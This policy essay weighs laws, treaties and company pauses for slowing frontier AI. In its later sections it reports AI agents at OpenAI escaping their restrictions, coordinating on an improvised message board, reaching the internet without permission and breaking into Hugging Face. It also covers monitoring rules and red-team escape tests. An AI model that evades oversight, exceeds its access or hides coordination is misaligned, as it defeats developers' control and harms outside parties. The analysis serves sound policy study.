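The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October is narrower than what Amodei proposed in his June essay. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. CNA describes the power as covering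 a model's "release or use", while Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* has "release or deployment". The difference could determine whether a judge could stop a company from using a model in its own research.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could stop research directly. An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not continue the same work under another name.

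The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide and must show adequate evidence for the order. If both use all the time allowed, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two orders can stop the work for 135 days before the Secretary has to make a new finding and renew the final order. A developer can challenge a final order in court, but the order stays in force when the case is filed. The penalty for disobeying an order can reach $10 million a day, and wilful violators risk ten years in prison.

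Under the bill, licensed auditors would examine the largest developers and report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives auditors a reason to be strict, but the bill weakens that incentive by protecting them from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

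The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary, a politician, rather than to experts. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can issue an order without that official's agreement, and can ignore an auditor's warning. The bill provides only for emergency intervention. Developers need no permission to begin work, and they can continue dangerous work as long as the danger is not yet imminent.

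The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, receive a report describing severe dangers and still release the model. It could also train and use the model internally throughout. The programme's longer-term purpose is to gather evidence, and the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. The bill had not moved beyond its referral to a committee in September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

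Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would expand CAISI without letting it approve models. The bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, move it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and give it a partly regulatory role, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. CAISI's director would license the private organisations that audit developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI could therefore revoke an auditor's licence, but that would not give it the power to stop a training run.

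In his November essay, published six weeks after his company's draft bill, Amodei proposes giving a body such as CAISI much more power. It would set and enforce capability thresholds, which he prefers to compute caps, and could block both training and deployment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could also block internal use. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the body would not need an imminent danger to use its power. The proposal is only an outline, and Diario TI reports that it gives no specific threshold values.

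Mowshowitz supports testing and audits but doubts they will constrain anyone. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he observes that the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, and asks what would follow from a bad result. He also thinks a determined company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. Amodei's thresholds would answer the question about bad results if a failed test led automatically to refusal.

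### Rules in Europe, China and the states

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model but cannot issue orders itself.

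The EU AI Act does not require prior approval. A developer must notify the Commission about a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Act also exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission cannot forbid a training run. The Commission's powers cover American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe.

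China comes closest to requiring approval of research itself. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, organisations whose AI research involves ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee, which must approve the work before it starts. Certain higher-risk projects also need a second review, normally within 30 days, by at least five experts convened by the authorities. These projects include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where people's safety is at risk.

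A committee appointed by the developer still makes the first decision. The authorities can also waive the second review where another approval procedure already covers ethics, which may be true of some public chatbots. The measures set no capability threshold, so a model's skill at cyberattacks or AI research does not by itself trigger the second review. China could add automated AI research to the list without creating a new institution, and American negotiators could ask for that even without a treaty.

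American states have mostly required disclosure. Amodei counts Illinois's SB 315, passed in early 2026, as a transparency law, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Such laws make developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents, but do not give experts a veto. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that published safety frameworks and risk assessments appear repeatedly in both state and international rules.

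Two California bills concern who would check AI models. The 2025 text of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify them, and certified developers would gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer that was refused it would go without that defence but could continue its work. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. This could keep bad auditors out of the market but would not restrict the models themselves.

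| Scheme | Can it stop training? | Can it stop internal use? | Can it stop release? | Who has the final word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2026 | No | No | Yes, for unacceptable risk | Government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not in press accounts | Unclear | Yes, for imminent risk | Federal judge |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for imminent risk | Yes, for imminent risk | Yes, for imminent risk | Secretary of Commerce, subject to the courts |
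| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | No | Only if the developer avoids testing | Nobody rules on safety |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | An agency such as CAISI |
| EU AI Act | No | Mostly no | Yes, in Europe | European Commission, subject to the courts |
| Illinois SB 315, California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No | Developer |
| China's ethics review | Yes, for covered projects | Only as part of a covered project | Only as part of a covered project | Ethics committee, then outside experts for listed projects |

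Like the bills for a pause, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

### Capture and the protection of incumbents

Regulatory capture occurs when companies come to control the decisions of the agency that oversees them. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, argues that hardly anyone outside the frontier companies has the expertise to audit them, and that the existing outside auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. If so, a law requiring audits would let Anthropic's associates supervise its competitors.

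The shortage of independent experts is a problem. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic over a warning threshold, which suggests that outside evaluators don't simply do what the company wants. Even so, OpenAI or Google could reasonably object to an auditor whose staff had recently worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's framework suggests that evaluators disclose their funding, shareholdings and past employment, wait before taking industry jobs, and be paid from a common fund. Assigning evaluators at random would help less at first, because only a few organisations are qualified. Public employees would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but the government would have to recruit them from the same small group.

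According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure and that Amodei had written nothing about how to control officials with a kill switch. Anthropic's June framework does address this. It suggests that the agency treat equally capable models alike, act only on listed grounds and seek its remedies in court, and that developers get a fast appeal.

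Rules that protect developers from officials can make it easier for developers to capture the review process. If the agency must rely on an auditor's findings instead of its own judgement, a hostile president cannot invent a danger, but the agency also cannot act when a lenient auditor hides a real one. One way to reduce both risks is to let either the agency or the auditor impose a short suspension, and require both to agree to extend it. A company would then have to win over two separately funded bodies to avoid a suspension, and a president could not keep a model off the market for long without the auditor's agreement.

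Approval also tends to favour large companies because its cost is roughly fixed. A $20 million review takes 0.2 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Le Pogam argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Anthropic's framework covers only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Hot Air repeats the complaint that 10²⁵ operations is only about 1 percent of what today's frontier models use, but the financial condition would exempt a start-up even if it trained a fairly large model.

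Another problem with the exemption is that efficiency gains may eventually let a small company build a dangerous model while staying below any fixed threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover such a company. This protects small developers better than it protects the public. Anthropic suggests moving over time to a threshold based on capabilities, which would track danger more closely but require the body to make more judgments.

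Some critics question the need for a veto. The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from AI Snake Oil, treats AI as a tool comparable to electricity, which people can keep under control without drastic policies. It argues that measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because its harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. The essay recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient. In the agent incidents of 2026, models evaded their developers' restrictions, which strengthens the case for outside checks, but the developers regained control. If these critics are right, a body with narrow, published triggers would do less damage than a general licensing system.

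Foreign models complicate the protection of incumbents. Freedom Bunker notes that Chinese developers published new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026, some of them up to 30 times cheaper to use than American models. If American law restrained only American developers, customers could switch to a Chinese model that no reviewer had examined. Applying the same tests to every model sold in the United States would partly solve that problem, but it would also encourage suspicion that safety rules are trade barriers. Hot Air already argues that Amodei's plan would push non-Western models out of the market. Publishing the tests and letting foreign developers appeal would make that charge easier to answer, though neither would stop Americans from downloading weights already public.

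## The case against acting alone

None of the measures described so far would stop a foreign developer from training a more capable model. Two groups of critics conclude that no company or country should restrain itself alone. One group wants a worldwide treaty. The other expects any such treaty to fail, and fears that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down.

### Why a halt may have to be worldwide

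*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. The researchers believe that AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. They note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, a risk no government would accept from a nuclear power plant. A misaligned superintelligence would endanger everyone, wherever it was built, so stopping one developer would only change who builds it.

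Scher and colleagues object to a lone pause mainly because it might gain too little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They want governments to be able to hold AI back for decades, because even a five-year pause might be too short.

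The argument therefore depends on how long alignment takes. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, a country could do a useful part of the work before its rivals caught up. Some researchers hope that AI models will soon do alignment research, which would shorten the work. Scher and colleagues reply that early models may not be capable enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Their reply is a good reason to prepare for a long halt, but it does not show that a short one would fail.

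A lone halt could also let the least cautious developers catch up, as Anthropic's research institute warned in June. Competitors cannot easily check that a developer has stopped, which gives them little reason to follow. This objection is strongest against a halt by one company. A US law would also bind the less cautious American developers, so it would help the least cautious only if foreign developers are less cautious than American ones.

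Many people inside the companies also see the problem as international. *Pacing the Frontier*, which many of them signed, says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, added that the idea "works only if it is done internationally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Amodei also signed, and four months later he delayed Anthropic's training run without waiting for anyone else. The statement is better evidence that employees want coordination than that they oppose one company slowing down first.

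The AI Futures Project also wants an agreement between the United States and China. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the project's Plan A as an arms control deal under which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead. Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040, while MIRI's draft would keep the halt in place until the danger had passed.

### What the treaty would forbid

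The draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in Senator Sanders's bill, and lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check how the chips in these facilities were being used. Coalition members would pressure countries that refused to join, starting with diplomacy and sanctions, and could eventually use other means to disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

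The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take 10²⁴ / 3ᵗ operations after *t* years. After about 4.2 years it would take 10²², below which nobody monitors training. Their co-author Peter Barnett cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year. At that rate, the same fall would take little more than a year. Scher and colleagues think the research ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

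The treaty's drafters admit that it would give up benefits from more capable AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist. Little in the talks between Washington and Beijing up to early December 2026 suggests that this has changed. A government that waited for the treaty before acting would therefore be choosing no restraint for now. To avoid that, the drafters propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as support grows.

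A signed treaty could also end badly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set criteria for when the whole agreement should end. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Such a treaty would give each member time to respond when another left, but not the decades that MIRI's researchers want.

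### The case for no brake

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US Under Secretary for Science, makes the most careful case against acting alone. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts rules on how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for example, but objects to rules meant to hold back the development of more capable models, because no country can control what developers elsewhere build.

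His main reason is that a treaty would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and count material, whereas people can copy a model's weights in seconds. From outside, a data centre that trains a model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can read the published methods. Open societies would comply openly while closed ones could cheat, so the treaty would restrain the wrong countries.

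Even without this problem, Koonin expects governments to break their promises once keeping them becomes expensive, as he thinks they did with agreements on greenhouse gases. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat would grow as models improved. Few people lose anything when a country forgoes nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and software developers would all lose something if their country held back AI. He doubts any administration could resist pressure from them indefinitely.

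Koonin concludes that the United States should aim to stay in front. He writes that slowing the West without slowing others equally would be "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". According to Koonin, President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft executive order on AI because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership. The order Trump issued in June 2026 instead invites developers to share models with federal evaluators voluntarily, and bars officials from reading it as permission for compulsory licensing. If fear of losing the lead can weaken even a testing requirement, a legal pause would face much greater resistance.

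Anthropic also wants a longer American lead. It has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading export controls and copying American models through distillation. It thinks the lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. A longer lead would give American developers more time to be careful, but the measures needed to get it could make China less willing to cooperate.

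Koonin's point about verification is strong for small models but weaker for frontier ones. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would know which sites to visit. It would be harder to establish what the chips are doing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe chips that would enforce a limit on computation or need a renewable licence to run, and a registry to track them. They concede that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use. The technical obstacles may therefore shrink with investment, but governments could not rely on these methods today.

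In arguing for staying ahead, Koonin also assumes that the main danger is a powerful model in the wrong hands. The agents that escaped their restrictions in 2026 belonged to American developers, so American leadership did not prevent the problem. He wrote in June, before OpenAI's July audit showed how far its agents had gone. But he does want developers to keep records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, which would help catch such failures.

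The benefits lost to a restraint depend on what it covers. MIRI's treaty and most proposals for a national pause would let people keep using existing models, so patients would keep today's diagnostic tools but might wait longer for better ones. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that the economy could double every year even during his slowdown. No economy like that has ever existed, but if his forecast were even partly right, Koonin's doctors and farmers would have much less reason to oppose a slowdown.

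### Spending the lead too early

More moderate critics accept that AI is dangerous and that governments may need to stop it, but argue that a country should not use up its lead too soon. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for six months now, while China continues at normal speed. The American lead would be only two months when AI models become able to do most AI research. American developers who then found a dangerous fault would have two months to fix it before a Chinese developer overtook them, and the government would have less room to pause again. These critics think Washington should seek an agreement with Beijing and create the legal power to stop its own developers, while saving most of its lead for the most dangerous period.

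Supporters of an early pause can answer that China might slow down too, because it would lack American models to learn from. But if Chinese developers depend only partly on American work, the gap would still narrow. Supporters can also answer that China might overtake the United States and then have enough of a lead to be careful itself, but this is reassuring only if China's developers can be trusted to use the time well.

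The objection is much weaker against small restraints. A country can destroy some of its nuclear weapons as a gesture and still keep enough to deter an attack. Similarly, a six-week delay leaves most of a lead of several months intact, and it can show whether anyone follows. If researchers can learn a lot from present models, as Amodei now believes, a month of study may also be more useful today than later, when everyone is in a hurry.

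### What a simple model of the race predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a mathematical model of the fear that a race to build AI will be careless. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

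A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

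*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from a careless victory. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

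Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its safety until it is only just sure of beating the runner-up. Its safety level is then Δ/*e*, where Δ is its capability advantage over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while an advantage of 0.2 reduces that level to 0.2. This supports the argument for saving the lead, at least while a race continues.

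In the model, one careful team also reduces the risk very little. In the five-team race where nobody knows any capability, every team chooses a safety level of 0.3. If one team raises its level to 0.4 and the others do not react, the chance of disaster falls only from 70 to about 69 percent, because the careful team usually loses. If all five raise their levels to 0.4, it falls to 60 percent, which supports the case for a treaty.

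There are exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Public information about capabilities can also be safer than private information when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

A treaty would reveal much about each country's capabilities, which seems worrying in this light, but openness can also build trust. If inspections made all five teams' capabilities public and halved their enmity, the chance of disaster would be 54 percent, compared with 70 percent when hostile teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects, and warn that secrecy can make agreement harder.

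These percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured *e* or *μ*, and the teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot negotiate. In the model, only the first finished AI can cause a disaster, whereas the agents of 2026 caused trouble during training and testing. A developer that isolates its agents properly removes that danger even if it loses the race.

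### Restraints that pay whatever rivals do

Some restraints help the country that adopts them even if its rivals ignore them. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir gives the example of requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force. An army whose weapons can escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first, so its commanders have reason to want the rule whatever the enemy does. Amir also recommends direct lines of communication for crises caused by automated systems. These benefit both sides, but one country cannot set them up alone.

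Amir thinks a pause fails because each side must give up an advantage on trust, while restraints that serve each side's own interests can build a record of good behaviour that governments could use as a basis for deeper cooperation. The same reasoning applies to AI companies. A developer that protects its weights from theft, isolates its test environments and keeps good records of incidents protects its own business. These measures hardly slow research, so they are easier to keep under competition, but they would not delay a capability that is dangerous no matter who has it.

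### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Waiting for a treaty is also risky because one may become harder to enforce each year. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to. The table gives examples from his four groups and shows whether he thinks governments could reverse them.

| What governments need | How they could lose it | Could they reverse it? |
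|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where the chips are | Smugglers and ordinary buyers spread chips too widely to trace | With difficulty |
| A training limit that still matters | Algorithms improve until a small, unmonitored set of chips is enough | Almost impossible |
| No dangerous model in existence | A developer trains a model that can automate AI research | Almost impossible |
| Political support | The public and the economy come to depend on ever better AI | With difficulty |

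Training a dangerous model would do the most damage to governments' future ability to control AI. A government can watch the large data centres that train frontier models, but a finished model runs on a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and no known method lets a developer prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor the use of even small groups of chips. Theft or public release of the weights would make that monitoring almost hopeless.

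This weakens the argument for saving the lead until later. Barnett stresses that there may be no visible point of no return, since nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do. A government that waits for the most dangerous moment may recognise it only afterwards. But if nobody can identify the danger point, officials also cannot tell whether they are acting years too early, so a costly halt would be hard to justify on this argument alone.

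Barnett therefore recommends steps that impose little burden now and do not stop research. Governments would identify existing stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, and fund ways to distinguish training from ordinary use. Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents, perhaps to inspectors who work on site, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. He thinks slowing AI and stopping it require largely the same systems. If so, a country that tracks its own chips for a compute cap is also building part of what a treaty would need, and its on-site inspectors gain experience that international inspectors could use.

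This kind of preparation can also work against a treaty. Barnett wants to keep chipmaking in a few places, partly through export controls, because a few factories are easier to watch. But Amir notes that within a year of Washington tightening its controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. If controls push China to build a separate supply chain, inspectors will eventually have more factories to watch, in a country with less reason to admit them.

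A legislature could go further and write a treaty's central rule into national law before other countries agree to it. For example, Congress could require an international body's approval for large training runs from a set date, which would give other governments a deadline for creating that body. If they missed it, the United States would have to halt its large training runs alone or back down. Congress could avoid this by making the law take effect only when China passed a matching one, but it would then need a way to check that China was obeying its own law.

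## Whether companies hold back when it costs them

Whether governments need to legislate depends partly on how companies behave when restraint hurts them. Amodei's race to the top requires at least one developer to give something up without being ordered to, while supporters of a law expect voluntary promises to fail once a competitor pulls ahead. The most informative cases are those where a company would have lost money, part of its lead or some of its managers' authority by holding back.

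### The 2023 open letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

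No developer announced a pause and no government imposed one. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's own plan and criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and it released the first Grok model in November.

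The letter's signatories wanted a shared halt, so each company could wait for the others to agree. The halt would also have burdened companies unevenly, because those behind GPT-4 could have kept training until they caught up, while OpenAI would have had to wait. Nor could anyone tell before a training run whether the resulting model would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter's failure is therefore good evidence that public appeals do not stop companies, but it shows little about whether a company would ever choose to stop.

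### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models' abilities required. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe.

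Anthropic widened the exceptions to its safety commitments as its models improved. In October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its own safeguards if another developer reached a capability threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the danger. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards were a burden on the company, since the filters use computing power and sometimes block legitimate users. But Anthropic kept its promise partly by relaxing it. About a week earlier, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against the most sophisticated insiders.

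Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company instead committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade others of the danger. Governments had not passed the regulation the company had hoped its example would encourage. No company could by itself provide the strictest safeguards, such as protection against foreign intelligence services. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping while competitors went ahead.

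These are reasonable arguments, and supporters of a law make much the same ones. But they applied in 2023 too, when Anthropic made the promise knowing it had competitors. Anthropic withdrew the promise when a rival was close behind, which is when it mattered most.

Yet Anthropic never publicly paused a training run while the strong promise was in force, and it has delayed one since. Amodei wrote that the November delay happened because Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong). The 2023 policy would have required a pause under almost the same condition. Anthropic no longer wanted that obligation, but it chose to delay the run for a few weeks.

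The law may now discourage strong promises. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes a justification. Anthropic did not cite this rule as a reason for version 3.0 of its framework, but any company covered by the rule has a motive to promise only what it is sure to do.

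### The four months without Mythos

Anthropic had planned to release its model Mythos in February 2026 but postponed broad access for four months. Amodei said the company needed the time to build protections against misuse, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, the company said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

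Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that Anthropic gave its Mythos model to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to everyone. The partners could use it to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group still reached Mythos on the day of the announcement.

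In an October post on X defending the race to the top, quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei also mentioned turning away firms under Chinese control. Both decisions plausibly cost the company sales, but no outsider has published an estimate of how much.

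R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, arguing that scarce computing power probably influenced the decision to limit access. It cites Anthropic's status page, which showed that the company's chatbot had been available 98.73 percent of the time over the previous 90 days, equivalent to about 27 hours of interruptions. A company that cannot serve its existing customers gives up less by withholding a large new model. However, Anthropic could have rationed Mythos by charging a high price for it, so the delay still had a cost despite the shortage.

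The danger, at least, seems to have been real. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that the largest technology and security companies had agreed to cooperate, and that a false claim would quickly have backfired. Romero's *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (2026) compares the decision with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold its language model GPT-2 because it did not know how people might misuse it. OpenAI then released larger and larger versions, and published the complete model within the year. Anthropic, by contrast, knew fairly precisely what Mythos could do.

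OpenAI soon said that it too would offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners, according to Big Technology. This is modest evidence for Amodei's claim that restraint spreads. But both companies were restricting who could buy a model, which does little to slow research. In his review of Amodei's November essay, thezvi finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

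### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before 27 June, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI wiped the message board at one stage, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

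After the break-in in July, OpenAI halted all work on its research computers in which a frontier model could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It then let individual projects resume as it secured them. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework.

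OpenAI disclosed the larger pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that the stricter security had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

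The new rules also shifted the burden of proof. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. Under that rule, staff might have stopped the evaluation after the uncertain alert of 27 June.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. By then it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model in early September, about four weeks after its first warning.

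On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run resumed, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

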